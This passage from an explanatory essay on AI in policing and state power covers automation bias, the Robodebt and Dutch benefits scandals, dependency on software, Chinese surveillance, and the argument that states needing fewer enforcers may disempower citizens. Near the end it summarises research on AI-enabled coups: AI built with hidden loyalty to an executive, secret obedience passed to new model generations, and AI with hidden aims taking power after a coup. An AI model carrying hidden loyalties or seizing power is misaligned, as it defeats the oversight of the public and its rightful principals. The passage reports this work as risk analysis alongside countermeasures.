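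The early London trial in which only 8 of 42 matches proved correct came close to such a test by accident. Fussey and Murray (2019), two academics who observed the deployments, recorded that officers rejected 16 of the alerts as not credible and accepted 26. Officers lost four of those 26 people in the crowd and stopped the other 22, of whom 14 were the wrong person. If all 16 rejected alerts were also wrong, the officers caught 16 of at least 30 false alerts, or roughly half. False alerts are much rarer now, but that does not mean officers have become better at spotting them, since the remaining ones probably involve the people who look most alike.

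Human review can fail even when a photograph is easy to interpret. In 2023 Dutch police fined a driver, Tim Hansen, €380 for using a phone at the wheel after a camera photographed him scratching his head. According to Hansen, a person had reviewed the photograph and confirmed the offence.

Fear of blame also encourages officers to follow the system. An officer who overrules an alert and lets a dangerous man go has to explain why, while an officer who follows a wrong alert can blame the machine. If the force holds the officer responsible anyway, the officer becomes what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled.

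### What experiments find

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes a weak form, in which people don't look at readily available contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they know of the evidence and follow the machine anyway. More time and better screens might help with the weak form, but they would do little for someone who has seen the evidence and still trusts the software more.

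The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work, or when they already viewed AI favourably.

Police officers may behave differently from online volunteers. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen showed 124 Dutch officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. Some recommendations matched what the officer was likely to think and others contradicted it, and only some came with an explanation. Officers trusted and followed advice that agreed with their own judgment, and the explanations made no measurable difference.

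These officers did not follow the machine blindly, but that is only partly reassuring, because a human check is most useful when the person and the machine make different mistakes. Software trained on police records will often reflect the officers' own assumptions about which streets and people are suspicious, and officers will tend to agree with it when it does.

Two Dutch experiments outside policing also found no automation bias. Participants assessed teachers using a prediction that contradicted other evidence. They gave the prediction no more weight when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. In one experiment, they were more willing to follow a negative prediction if the teacher belonged to a stereotyped ethnic minority, regardless of where the prediction came from.

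Training and stakes seem to help people resist wrong advice from AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public on an identification task. On easy cases where the AI was wrong, the West Point group's odds of following its advice were about 0.39 times the public's, after adjusting for differences such as age and trust in AI. If 20% of the public followed the bad advice, about 9% of a comparable West Point group would. The estimate is imprecise, and the ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8.

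*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found a similar pattern across the literature. Nine of the studies it collected reported automation bias and four did not. All four used experts doing tasks like their real work, while five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the answer. When studies with experts and realistic tasks did find the bias, they found much less of it. But experiments are short, and an officer may be less careful on the four-hundredth alert of the month, after 399 correct ones, than in a study.

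People can also overrule machines too often. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied American judges who could depart from an algorithm's recommendation when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, measured by misconduct among the people they released. For most of them, the overrides were no better than chance.

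A technical fault caused the screening tool at a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to display some wrong risk scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were more likely to depart from the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. They had talked to the caller and could look up the family's records, which gave them grounds for doubt that an officer who sees only a score doesn't have.

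### Robodebt

Two of the best-documented failures of automated enforcement come from welfare administration. They are useful here because both governments later investigated how the human checks had worked.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used no AI, was meant to find people who had received too much in benefits. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office held annual figures, so the computer divided the year's income by 26. If someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months with no income, averaging gave A$1,000 for every fortnight, and the system treated the person as having hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits.

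Staff had previously investigated about 20,000 such discrepancies a year themselves. Under Robodebt, the department sent up to 20,000 letters a week and left recipients to prove the computer wrong, often with payslips from years before. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

The scheme began in July 2015, and the government relied on averaging until November 2019 despite warnings. Lawyers in the social services department had advised in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law. From 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the appeals tribunal, ruled against debts based on averaging in several cases. The department did not appeal, so the rulings stayed unpublished and bound nobody else, and it kept using the method. Nobody with the power to stop the scheme acted on the error that the people checking it had found.

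The government refunded the money and settled a class action, and in 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million. A royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "crude and cruel". In 2024 the public service commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached its code of conduct, though it could not punish those who had already left.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, mostly between 2005 and 2019. The government initially estimated that about 26,000 parents were affected, and has since recognised more than 40,000 as victims. The authority often made families repay all their childcare benefit over a small mistake, such as a missing signature or an unpaid contribution, and some families owed tens of thousands of euros.

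From 2013 the authority also used a self-learning model to choose which applications to examine. For some years, one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Staff reviewed the applications with the highest scores, but Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that they received no information about why the model had scored an application highly.

The model caused only part of the scandal. Officials demanded all-or-nothing repayments because of how they read the law, and the country's highest administrative court upheld that reading until October 2019. Many parents came under suspicion through ordinary fraud investigations. With better software, officials would have applied the same harsh rule to different families.

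The national ombudsman criticised the tax authority's conduct in 2017, but a parliamentary inquiry did not report until December 2020. The government resigned the next month. Prime Minister Mark Rutte won the following election and stayed in office. Prosecutors declined to bring charges. The data protection regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million, but the money stayed within the state.

Both governments took years to correct course, although each could have stopped at any time. Australia quickly gave up averaging once it was about to lose in court. Both cases were therefore failures of delegation and accountability, and neither was a complete handover of control.

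### How dependency forms

Dependency means being unable to stop using a system because the people and skills it replaced are gone. It usually starts when a system saves working time. In October 2026 Dubai's government approved 93 AI agents meant to free 812,000 working hours (Saseendran, 2026, *Dubai launches “City AI Agent” to understand residents' needs and revolutionise services*). At 1,800 hours a year, that is about 450 full-time jobs. If the government moves those employees to other work, it can move them back, but if it lets them go, their old work gets done only while the software runs.

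Police forces lose skills more slowly than they lose posts. Suppose a force adopts report-drafting software and replaces 8% of its officers each year. After ten years, about 57% of its officers (1 − 0.92¹⁰) will have joined since the software arrived, including many of the sergeants who train recruits. These officers may never have written a report without the software.

People who know the work can also get worse at it after they start using AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres where doctors began using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of cases before AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The drop took only months, but the study was observational and the patients in the two periods may have differed.

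A city can cope without the software if its staff keep their skills. In March 2018 hackers disabled part of Baltimore's automated dispatch system. Dispatchers still knew how to pass on emergency calls by hand, and did so for about 17 hours. Airline pilots practise flying by hand to keep their skills, and a police force could similarly draft reports or dispatch patrols without software for a few days each year. This practice would take up some of the staff time that the software was bought to save.

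Not every AI system creates dependency. Los Angeles dropped PredPol and Chicago let its gunshot-sensor contract lapse without obvious difficulty, because both tools had supplemented police work rather than replacing it. A force that switched off live facial recognition would be back where it was a few years ago. But if a force switched off a system that answers and sorts emergency calls after the call-takers had gone, callers would be left waiting on the line. The risk of dependency is greatest where a force adopts AI because it is losing staff, as the Met is.

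### Where delegation has stopped

EU rules for police prohibit decisions that significantly harm a person if they rest solely on automated processing, unless a law allows it and provides safeguards, including the right to have a person intervene. A nominal human check could be enough to avoid this prohibition. In 2023 the EU's highest court partly addressed this problem in a case about credit scores, ruling under the general data protection law that a score can itself count as the decision if the lender relies heavily on it. If courts extended this reasoning to policing, the prohibition would also apply when an officer approves whatever the software proposes.

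Prosecutors have blocked some AI-drafted police reports because they have to defend those reports in court. In September 2024 the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told police not to submit reports written with AI. It feared that officers would swear to statements containing errors they had missed. This limit works without new legislation because police have little use for a report that prosecutors won't use.

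High error rates have kept a person in the process elsewhere. In 2020 Detroit's police chief, James Craig, said that facial recognition used alone would misidentify people around 96% of the time. His force kept using it with human analysts, and later agreed in its settlement with Robert Williams not to arrest anyone based on a match alone.

Officers resist too, though usually by ignoring the software. *Technologies of Crime Prediction* (Brayne and Christin, 2021) describes police and court staff who put off using predictive tools or worked around them, partly because they thought the tools threatened their expertise and let managers monitor them. Police in Plainfield hardly used their forecasts. Such resistance protects officers' discretion but doesn't necessarily protect the public, and it may fade as officers who trained with the tools replace those who did not.

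People still decide when to use force. In November 2022, San Francisco's legislators voted to let police use robots to kill in extreme situations, then reversed the decision a week later after protests. Protesters objected even though an officer would have controlled the robot and made every decision.

Limits based on safety can disappear as the technology improves. Autonomy Global's *FAA Sharpens Drone Rules for First Responders* describes a period when the FAA reviewed police requests for one pilot to fly several drones case by case, because its first priority was the safety of aircraft and people on the ground. In March 2026, with software that could route the drones and land them in an emergency, the agency introduced a faster approval process. The FAA had been considering whether one pilot could safely manage four aircraft, but it is outside an aviation regulator's remit to judge whether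 one person can pay proper attention to what four cameras are filming.

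## What changes when the state needs fewer people to enforce its rules

A police force needs fewer pilots if one pilot can fly four drones, and fewer detectives if software searches the footage. Kulveit and colleagues argue that staff reductions like these, repeated across a government, would remove much of its reason to look after its citizens. Their argument is about AI that does most of the work in an economy, which is far more than police software does. Policing still matters to it because a government needs people who are willing to enforce its rules.

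### Why governments need people

The first premise is that states serve their citizens partly because they depend on them. Governments need taxes, workers and soldiers, and they need most people to obey the law without being forced. A government that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs a willing army has a reason to extend political rights. Even dictators need people to staff the secret police. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may do more than elections to keep governments responsive, although elections are more visible.

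The second premise concerns the police, intelligence services and armed forces through which a state enforces its rules. A government can do only so much harm to the people it recruits its officers from, because those officers might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. They can also refuse particular orders. In the Philippines in 1986, troops declined to attack the crowds protecting a group of rebel officers, and President Ferdinand Marcos fled within days. In Beijing in 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his soldiers against the protesters around Tiananmen Square. The authorities jailed him, and other officers led the troops in.

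Police officers can stop an order by refusing it only if enough of them refuse. Suppose a police force has 5,000 officers and needs 1,000 of them to clear a square. The order fails only if more than 80% refuse. If drones and software cut the number needed to 200, it fails only if more than 96% refuse. In general, the share who refuse must exceed 1 − m/N, where m is the number of officers the task needs and N is the size of the force.

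If the government then cuts the force to 1,000, the threshold returns to 80%. On this arithmetic, AI that saves labour evenly does not make refusal less effective. But the government chooses which 1,000 officers to keep, and 200 loyal people are easier to find than 1,000. If the order needs no officers at all, their refusal cannot stop it.

The third premise is that AI removes these needs. If AI does most of the work, most tax revenue will come from the companies that own it, and the government will have less reason to invest in people's skills. Machines can also watch a population and, eventually, use force. Kulveit and colleagues point out that machines are attractive to a ruler because, as long as they remain under control, they don't build rival power bases, take bribes or object on grounds of conscience. Rivalry between countries adds pressure to adopt them. The law might also become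 harder to use if AI drafts and interprets rules so complex that citizens need AI to understand them.

The last premise is that a system able to prevent crime can also prevent protest. Software that detects a crowd gathering for a riot can also detect one gathering for a march. A state with sufficiently advanced AI might break up opposition before it puts pressure on the government.

Kulveit and colleagues concede that in such a state crime and petty corruption might fall, tax revenue might rise and public services might work better. Elections could continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass and what existing laws meant. Citizens who objected would have little leverage. In a worse version, the state comes to treat people's involvement in government as a security risk.

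The concession means that a fall in crime is not evidence against the argument. It also makes the argument hard to test, because a well-run democracy and a state that no longer needs its citizens could have the same crime rate. The paper suggests measuring other things, including how far AI has taken over legal work and the security apparatus, and whether democratic procedures still change outcomes. The last measure is the most useful for policing. A researcher could count how often an elected council votes to restrict a police tool and how often the police then comply, as they failed to do in New Orleans.

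### The comparison with oil states

No state has yet stopped needing its citizens' work, so Kulveit and colleagues use the nearest existing case, the rentier state, whose government lives largely on income such as oil revenue. Such a government needs little tax from ordinary people, which weakens their claim on it, and it can use that income to keep the elite and the army loyal. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing the use of AI models, makes the same comparison and urges governments to pass the tax early, while they still need their citizens enough to want to protect them.

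Research on oil and democracy only partly supports this comparison. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and reported in 2011 that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that oil did start to hinder democracy after the 1970s, when governments took over income that had previously gone to foreign companies. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. AI revenue would therefore probably do more to help an existing autocracy survive than to turn a democracy into one.

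AI revenue also differs from oil revenue. A state that owns an oilfield receives the money directly, whereas AI profits go first to companies, which can lobby against taxes or move abroad. The government might then need the companies more than it needs its citizens. But the comparison with oil understates the danger in one respect. Oil money only pays for police officers, who can still refuse orders, while AI might replace them.

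Taxing AI to support people who have lost their jobs wouldn't fully solve the problem either. Kulveit and colleagues note that citizens would then depend for their income on a state that no longer relied on their taxes.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best evidence that AI helps a government suppress protest comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched 9,267 incidents of unrest reported in the news between 2014 and 2020 with a database of nearly three million government purchasing contracts. The incidents included protests, political demands and threats, such as to boycott. The paper picked out the contracts in which police and other security agencies bought from makers of facial recognition, then compared prefectures, the administrative areas below provinces, quarter by quarter.

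A simple comparison could mislead, because a fast-growing city might have both more protests and a larger police budget. The researchers therefore also used the weather, since a thunderstorm can affect whether people protest on a given day but has no obvious direct effect on what the police buy three months later. An algorithm searched combinations of 18 weather variables for those that best predicted local unrest, accounting for same-day unrest elsewhere in China. The researchers then looked only at the unrest that these combinations predicted. Bad weather could still affect purchases by damaging the local economy, but controlling for local income and government revenue did not change the result.

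The paper's estimates are in standard deviations, which measure how much a quantity typically varies. One standard deviation of unrest is about 18.5 incidents per quarter, far more than the average of 2.4, because a few places have a great deal of unrest. The third column below converts the first two results into contracts and cameras.

| Change | Effect | In plainer units |
|---|---|---|
| Unrest up by one standard deviation | Facial recognition contracts up by 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter; 0.35 to 0.38 using weather | 0.7 extra contracts; 1.2 to 1.3 using weather |
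| Unrest up by one standard deviation | Purchases of surveillance cameras up by 0.42 to 0.44 standard deviations; 0.56 to 0.60 using weather | About 5,400 extra cameras; 7,100 to 7,600 using weather |
| Past purchases of facial recognition up by one standard deviation | Weather that favours unrest has about a quarter less effect | – |
| Past purchases of facial recognition and cameras together up by one standard deviation | The same weather has less than half its usual effect | – |

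Security agencies evidently responded to unrest by buying facial recognition. The simple comparison implies one extra contract for about every 26 incidents, and the weather method implies one for every 14 or 15. The weather estimate is less reliable than it looks, because it depends on how the method randomly divides the data. Across 100 random divisions, the median estimate was 0.24, about a third below the main estimate and close to that of the simple comparison.

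Measuring whether the purchases then reduced unrest was harder, since places with more unrest buy more. Beraja and colleagues found that the same weather produced less unrest where security agencies already had more facial recognition. The estimated reduction was a quarter, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about half. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies had no clear effect on unrest, which makes it less likely that well-run local governments explain the result. Cameras without facial recognition also had no clear effect.

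The study also bears on the claim that AI lets a state manage with fewer people. A year after buying facial recognition, police departments hired fewer new officers, and more of the new hires worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is the closest thing to direct evidence for that part of the argument. The change is a small step, though, because the prefectures in the data hired an average of 59 officers a year, and a force can hire fewer people for a while and still have plenty. The study did not examine whether the remaining officers were any less able to refuse an order.

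Beraja and colleagues claim only that AI has become part of the Chinese state's means of coercion. They do not think that China owes its political stability mainly to AI, at least "yet". Their data can't show whether people stayed at home out of fear or because officials had dealt with their complaints.

### Xinjiang

In Xinjiang, in far western China, one system serves both crime prevention and political control. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) describes this system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which gathers data on everyone in the region. The group obtained the app that officials use with the platform and had a security company reverse engineer it. This revealed the tasks officials received through the app, but not how the central system worked.

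The platform collects records from cameras, checkpoints, petrol stations, electricity meters and devices that detect nearby phones. It looks for irregularities, such as a person driving a car registered to someone else, using more electricity than normal or leaving their registered area without permission. It then assigns an official an "investigative mission" to question the person and report back. The app lists 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp, and treats avoiding the front door as a warning sign. It also sends officials to question the relatives of people who have a new phone number or foreign contacts.

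The Xinjiang authorities used the platform to help decide whom to evaluate for detention, in a campaign that put up to a million people in political education camps. The platform also sent warnings to checkpoints, which could confine a person to their home district. *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, reports that officials often gave people 100-point scores and deducted points for growing a beard, being aged 15 to 55 or simply being Uyghur, the region's largest Muslim ethnic group.

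The Xinjiang government told Kang that it uses surveillance to "prevent and combat terrorist and criminal activity" and targets no ethnic group. The scoring contradicts the claim about ethnicity. The claim about terrorism is partly true, because Xinjiang had suffered attacks, including a market bombing in its capital in 2014. But Human Rights Watch found that many, perhaps most, of the behaviours the platform looked for had no clear connection to terrorism. Maya Wang, a researcher at the group, has called the use of predictive policing there a "pseudoscientific fig leaf" for repression, according to the South China Morning Post.

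Police elsewhere in China use similar tools on people with ordinary grievances. Kang describes the Yangs, a farming family in the eastern province of Jiangsu who have spent years contesting the seizure of their land. The authorities receive details of their train tickets, hotel bookings, calls and messages. The family has tried about 20 times in recent years to travel to Beijing to complain, and masked men have stopped them, often before they set off. Police can use the same system to keep both fugitives and petitioners from boarding trains.

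Xinjiang fits the last of the four premises much better than the third. The platform did not let the state manage with fewer people. From 2014 the authorities sent 200,000 officials to visit and monitor households, and one official complained that colleagues' eyes were red from following up the platform's alerts. Much of the software seemed to consist of simple "if this, then investigate" rules, so it left most of the labour to people.

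It did, however, make those people easier to control. The app recorded officials' locations when they filed information and scored them on how well they completed their tasks. Officials who fell short risked detention, because the campaign also detained those it considered disloyal, and officials from ethnic minorities were in particular danger. A government can therefore make it harder for its officers to refuse orders by watching them as closely as it watches everyone else, without replacing any of them. Kulveit and colleagues concentrate on replacement, but monitoring needs much less advanced technology and was already in use in Xinjiang in 2017.

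### Rulers, vendors or machines

In Xinjiang, citizens lost a great deal of control to the state. Communist Party leaders gained that control, and party officials kept what they already had. The Japan Times (2021) describes an Australian Strategic Policy Institute report on the party's Political and Legal Affairs Commission. The commission manages predictive policing itself in Xinjiang, while elsewhere in China it mostly coordinates the work of other bodies.

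Companies profited from Chinese surveillance, and some gained expertise. Firms that won a security contract after local unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 49%, according to Beraja and colleagues. They were also more likely to start exporting than firms with other government contracts. Earlier, American companies had supplied much of the equipment. After the Xinjiang riots of 2009, IBM offered Chinese officials technology to "prevent problems before they happen".

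But a supplier can earn money from a government without controlling it. IBM says it has prohibited sales to police in Xinjiang and Tibet since 2015, and other American companies left after the United States imposed sanctions. Kang reports that Chinese firms built on the American technology and in some cases replaced it, and the surveillance continued. The replacement is incomplete, since China still pays to maintain a good deal of American software. Few governments have an AI industry large enough to replace even this much, and a town council that rents its cameras from a single company depends more on its supplier than China does.

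The fullest case that AI will strengthen rulers is in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought. It considers AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. The paper starts from much the same observation as Kulveit's second premise, that even dictators need other people and that this spreads power around. It then describes three ways such AI could let a very small group take over a country, including an established democracy.

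The risk most relevant to policing is AI that is openly loyal to one leader. If an army buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which comes first when they conflict, the robots may carry out an illegal order that soldiers would have refused. A head of state could reasonably defend this arrangement on the grounds that they lawfully command the army, and a war or other emergency would make it harder to oppose. A plotter would not have to control the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest did not intervene.

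A company could also build a hidden loyalty into its AI systems. An executive might instruct the systems that develop new models to make each new generation secretly obey that executive, until one controlled military equipment. The vendor would then have real control over the state. Third, a few executives or officials could get sole access to the most capable systems and use them to plan a takeover, break into military computers or build weapons.

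Forethought says all three depend on AI far more capable than what existed in April 2025, when it wrote the report. Its scenarios illustrate how a takeover could happen but give little idea of how likely one is. Forethought also thinks countermeasures could make the risk very low. It recommends buying military AI from several suppliers, auditing models for hidden loyalties, training AI to follow the law, and ensuring that no one person can direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

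Rulers could instead lose control themselves. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that as governments build AI further into surveillance, identification and other basic functions, they become less able to govern the technology. One reason is that they come to depend on AI as people and skills disappear. Another is that the work becomes too fast or complicated to check. Kulveit and colleagues expect officials who review AI decisions to need more AI for the review, which would help little if the second system shares the first one's faults.

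One of these outcomes could follow the other. A leader who used AI to seize power would have to trust it with weapons and administration, and would have pushed aside the soldiers and civil servants who might have restrained the AI or helped if it stopped obeying. Forethought acknowledges that if the AI had hidden aims of its own, it might take power for itself after the coup.

Rulers have good reasons to avoid handing control to AI systems. Dictators have long divided their security forces into rival services so that no general could overthrow them, and they could divide their AI systems among rival suppliers for the same reason. A president who would never let one general command every soldier is unlikely to knowingly let one program do so. The danger is greater if a rival country seems about to gain an advantage, or if each step looks harmless, because even rulers who want to keep control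 may not notice that they are losing it.

So far, the evidence from policing suggests that AI gives rulers more control. In the two studies of China, governments watch citizens more closely and, in Xinjiang, also supervise their own officials more closely. Neither study describes a government that can no longer direct its systems. That may be because the systems were simple, since Human Rights Watch examined software from 2017 and the contracts that Beraja and colleagues studied ended in 2019.

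### Elections, courts and resistance

The argument from dependence rests largely on how governments treat people they do not need. Pensioners are already a large group of this kind in democracies. They do little paid work, usually pay less tax than they did when working and do not serve in the army, yet governments spend heavily on them. Britain's "triple lock" raises the state pension each year by the highest of inflation, average earnings growth and 2.5%. Pensioners vote in large numbers and politicians are afraid to offend them, so votes can evidently protect people whose labour the state doesn't need.

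The example of pensioners counts against the view that political rights fade as soon as the economic reason for them has gone. But pensioners are a minority in a country where most other adults work, and many of those workers expect to draw a pension themselves or have parents who already do. Nobody knows whether votes would protect people as well if hardly anyone's labour mattered.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, relies on votes in a similar way. It suggests that voters could ban AI from critical sectors, license it according to its record of trustworthiness, or require developers to train systems differently so that they don't all share the same goals. A country could apply the ban to policing by reserving arrests and the use of force for human officers, but it would have to act while votes still had their usual effect. Kulveit and colleagues regard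 limits on AI as stopgaps, because a country that accepts them may fall behind others that don't.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues leave out resistance. They describe many processes that reinforce each other and hardly any that counteract them, as if people would lose power without organising against it. Jedlička points to the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and to recent strikes by Hollywood writers over AI. People who lose jobs to AI will often be skilled professionals, and may be better at organising than earlier workers were. People whose income depends on AI might also form a bloc to defend it.

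He also doubts that the same thing would happen everywhere. The European Union has stricter AI rules and stronger protection for workers than the United States, and China's government tightly controls the technology and what people say about it. Countries could therefore follow different paths, with some reversals, instead of one "global and permanent" loss of power.

The criticism is right that the paper says too little about conflict. China's security agencies would not have bought so much equipment after protests if people were as passive as the paper sometimes implies. But the Luddites are an awkward example. Jedlička accepts that their direct impact was short-lived, and one reason is that the British government sent about 12,000 soldiers who were willing to suppress them. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to resist but worry that a future government could defeat them without needing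 anyone's consent. To answer this concern, a critic has to show that people would organise before the government had such power, or that something other than officers' reluctance would restrain it.

Courts and independent agencies could still check a government that needs fewer people to enforce its rules. Judges do not need citizens' labour to rule against a government, and prosecutors in King County turned away AI-written police reports to protect their own cases. But a court's power depends on whether others carry out its rulings. In June 2015, a Chinese judge ruled that officials had seized the Yang family's land illegally. Within weeks, police used the national surveillance system to find and round up hundreds of human rights lawyers across the country. The authorities then told the family that the judgment no longer stood.

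The protection can be much stronger in a democracy, as South Korea showed in December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Enough legislators got inside to vote 190 to 0 to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it within hours. The Constitutional Court, which removed him from office the following April, said the legislators had been able to vote so quickly because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly.

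Parliament and the court both did their jobs, but reluctant soldiers gave parliament time to act. Machines that obeyed the president without hesitation would have made the outcome much less certain. Machines trained to put the law first, as Forethought recommends, might have refused to enter the building. Replacing officers with AI can therefore preserve the possibility of refusal, but it moves the decision about when to refuse from thousands of people to whoever writes the AI's instructions. A president planning to declare martial law would want to help write them.

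## Whether accountability costs effectiveness

Answering to judges, auditors and the people they arrest takes time that police could spend on patrols and investigations. If such checks let many criminals escape, officials would have a reason to weaken them whenever AI seemed to be working. Some checks slow the police down, while others save work or help win the public's cooperation.

### Delegation to software

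Economists and political scientists analyse delegation with principal-agent theory. A principal, such as a city council, gives a task to an agent, such as a police chief, who knows more about the work and may have different aims. The council cannot watch everything the chief does, so it judges the chief by results and relies on rewards and threats. Delegation usually forms a chain, from voters to politicians to police chiefs to officers, and now to software.

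Wuttke and colleagues treat government AI as a new kind of agent. Its output can depart from what the government wants because of biased training data or a badly specified objective, even though software has no ambitions and does not shirk. The supplier also has interests of its own, and a city that buys a standard product may have little say over the terms.

Wuttke and colleagues ask three questions about delegation. For a program that scores people for their risk of violence, these are whether an officer or a court can find out why a score is high, whether someone with a high score can get a person to reconsider it, and whether the police force could return to making its own assessments. People who cannot learn the reasons for a score will struggle to challenge it, and winning a challenge achieves little if the force cannot manage without the software.

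The theory also helps to explain "failure by success", in which early gains hide a later loss of control. Governments want capable agents, but the more an agent's ability exceeds their own, the harder it is for them to judge its work or overrule it. This is especially true once they have responded to good early results by keeping fewer experts.

### The British experiment

Wuttke and colleagues ran a preregistered survey experiment on how the public reacts to such delegation, and analysed answers from 1,198 people in the United Kingdom. Each person read three short descriptions, one each about tax returns, welfare claims and bail decisions. For each topic, people were randomly assigned to read about human officials, AI and its benefits, or AI with the same benefits and one serious problem.

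Each problem corresponded to one of the three questions. In one version, the government had become dependent on the AI. In another, people could hardly challenge the AI's decisions, and in the third, nobody could find out how it reached them. After each vignette, participants used seven-point scales to rate their trust in government and their sense that people were losing control over important decisions.

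| Vignette | Trust in government | Sense of lost control |
|---|---|---|
| Human officials | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| AI with benefits, but dependency | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| AI with benefits, but hard to challenge | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| AI with benefits, but impossible to understand | 2.66 | 5.43 |

Reading about the benefits raised trust by half a point but also made people feel less in control. Reading about dependency reduced their sense of control much more. After the vignette about human officials, 45.4% of people scored above the midpoint of the scale for lost control, compared with 81.6% after the one about dependency. Between 65.6% and 70.5% of people wanted the government to use less AI after reading a vignette that described one of the problems.

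The bail vignettes, which are the closest to policing, produced similar results. Describing the benefits raised the sense of lost control by 0.43 points, and describing dependency raised it by 1.20. The effect on trust was less consistent across topics. In the welfare vignettes, neither dependency nor the difficulty of challenging decisions had a clear effect on trust.

The experiment probably overstates how strongly people would react to a mere risk, because the vignettes use strong language and describe the problems as having already happened. In the dependency version, the tax office has laid off its auditors and cannot trace the cause of systematic errors. Another version ends with a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus". No group read about human officials who ignored appeals or gave no reasons, so some of the reaction may be to bad government in general. The experiment also cannot show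 whether safeguards would restore the sense of control, because no group read about AI with a working appeals process.

Vignettes also cannot show what people would do. Participants answered a few minutes after reading about an imaginary system, and their answers had no consequences for them. Someone who says the government should use less AI may still vote for a mayor who buys more of it, if other issues matter more to them. The participants also came from an online panel, not a random sample of the population.

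### What checks cost

Some evidence suggests that legal limits on the police can raise crime. In 1961 the US Supreme Court required every state to exclude evidence that police had obtained illegally. About half the states already did so. In *Effects of Criminal Procedure on Crime Rates* (2003), Raymond Atkins and Paul Rubin compared them with the states that had to change, and estimated that the ruling raised burglary by 6.3%, robbery by 7.7% and assault by 18%. The assault figure is a reason for caution, because evidence from searches should matter less for assault than for theft. Something else may have been pushing up crime in the states that had to change.

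Investigating police misconduct can reduce crime or increase it. In *Policing the Police* (2020), Tanaya Devi and Roland Fryer studied federal investigations of American police departments. Most were followed by less crime. But in five cities, where the investigation came after a death or shooting that had caused national outrage, crime rose sharply, with almost 900 more homicides over two years than expected. The most likely reason is that officers did less policing. In Chicago, police contacts with civilians fell by almost 90% in the month after the investigation was announced. An audit does not make software do less work, so this effect should be smaller for AI, although the officers who use it might still do less.

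The clearest conflict between accountability and effectiveness in AI policing concerns the match threshold for facial recognition. In 2024, tests showed that the software British police used to search stored photographs was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. Police leaders raised the threshold to reduce the bias. They reversed the decision the next month, after forces complained of getting fewer leads, The Guardian reported in December 2025. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%.

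Making the searches fairer meant that 42 fewer in every 100 produced a lead, but those leads would have been only possible matches, not confirmed identifications. If a quarter of them had pointed to the right person, forces lost 10 or 11 correct identifications and avoided more than 30 leads to the wrong person. Nobody can judge whether the change was worthwhile without knowing how many of the leads were correct. Better software could also reduce the conflict between fairness and effectiveness. The Home Office says that forces will be able to adopt a new algorithm for these searches from 2027, and that tests found it highly accurate and unbiased.

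Getting a warrant takes time, though often not much. In a 2013 case, Chief Justice John Roberts noted that judges in Kansas had returned emailed warrants in under 15 minutes. Such a delay could matter in a kidnapping, but it makes no practical difference to a detective trying to identify someone from a photograph taken at a bank weeks earlier.

Police also argue that openness helps criminals avoid them. A randomised trial in the Indian state of Rajasthan supports this for the location of checkpoints. Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and colleagues, in *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (2019), compared drunk-driving checkpoints that stayed in one place with checkpoints that moved. The moving ones reduced accidents at night by 17% and deaths by 25%. The fixed ones had no significant effect, apparently because drivers learned where they were and took other roads.

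A force therefore has a good reason not to announce exactly where it will be tonight. It has no such reason to withhold its error rates, its rules for putting someone on a watchlist or how many arrests led to convictions, because a wanted man gains almost nothing from knowing them. Some technical details, such as which disguises defeat the software, would help him, but an independent inspector can examine those in confidence.

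### What checks save

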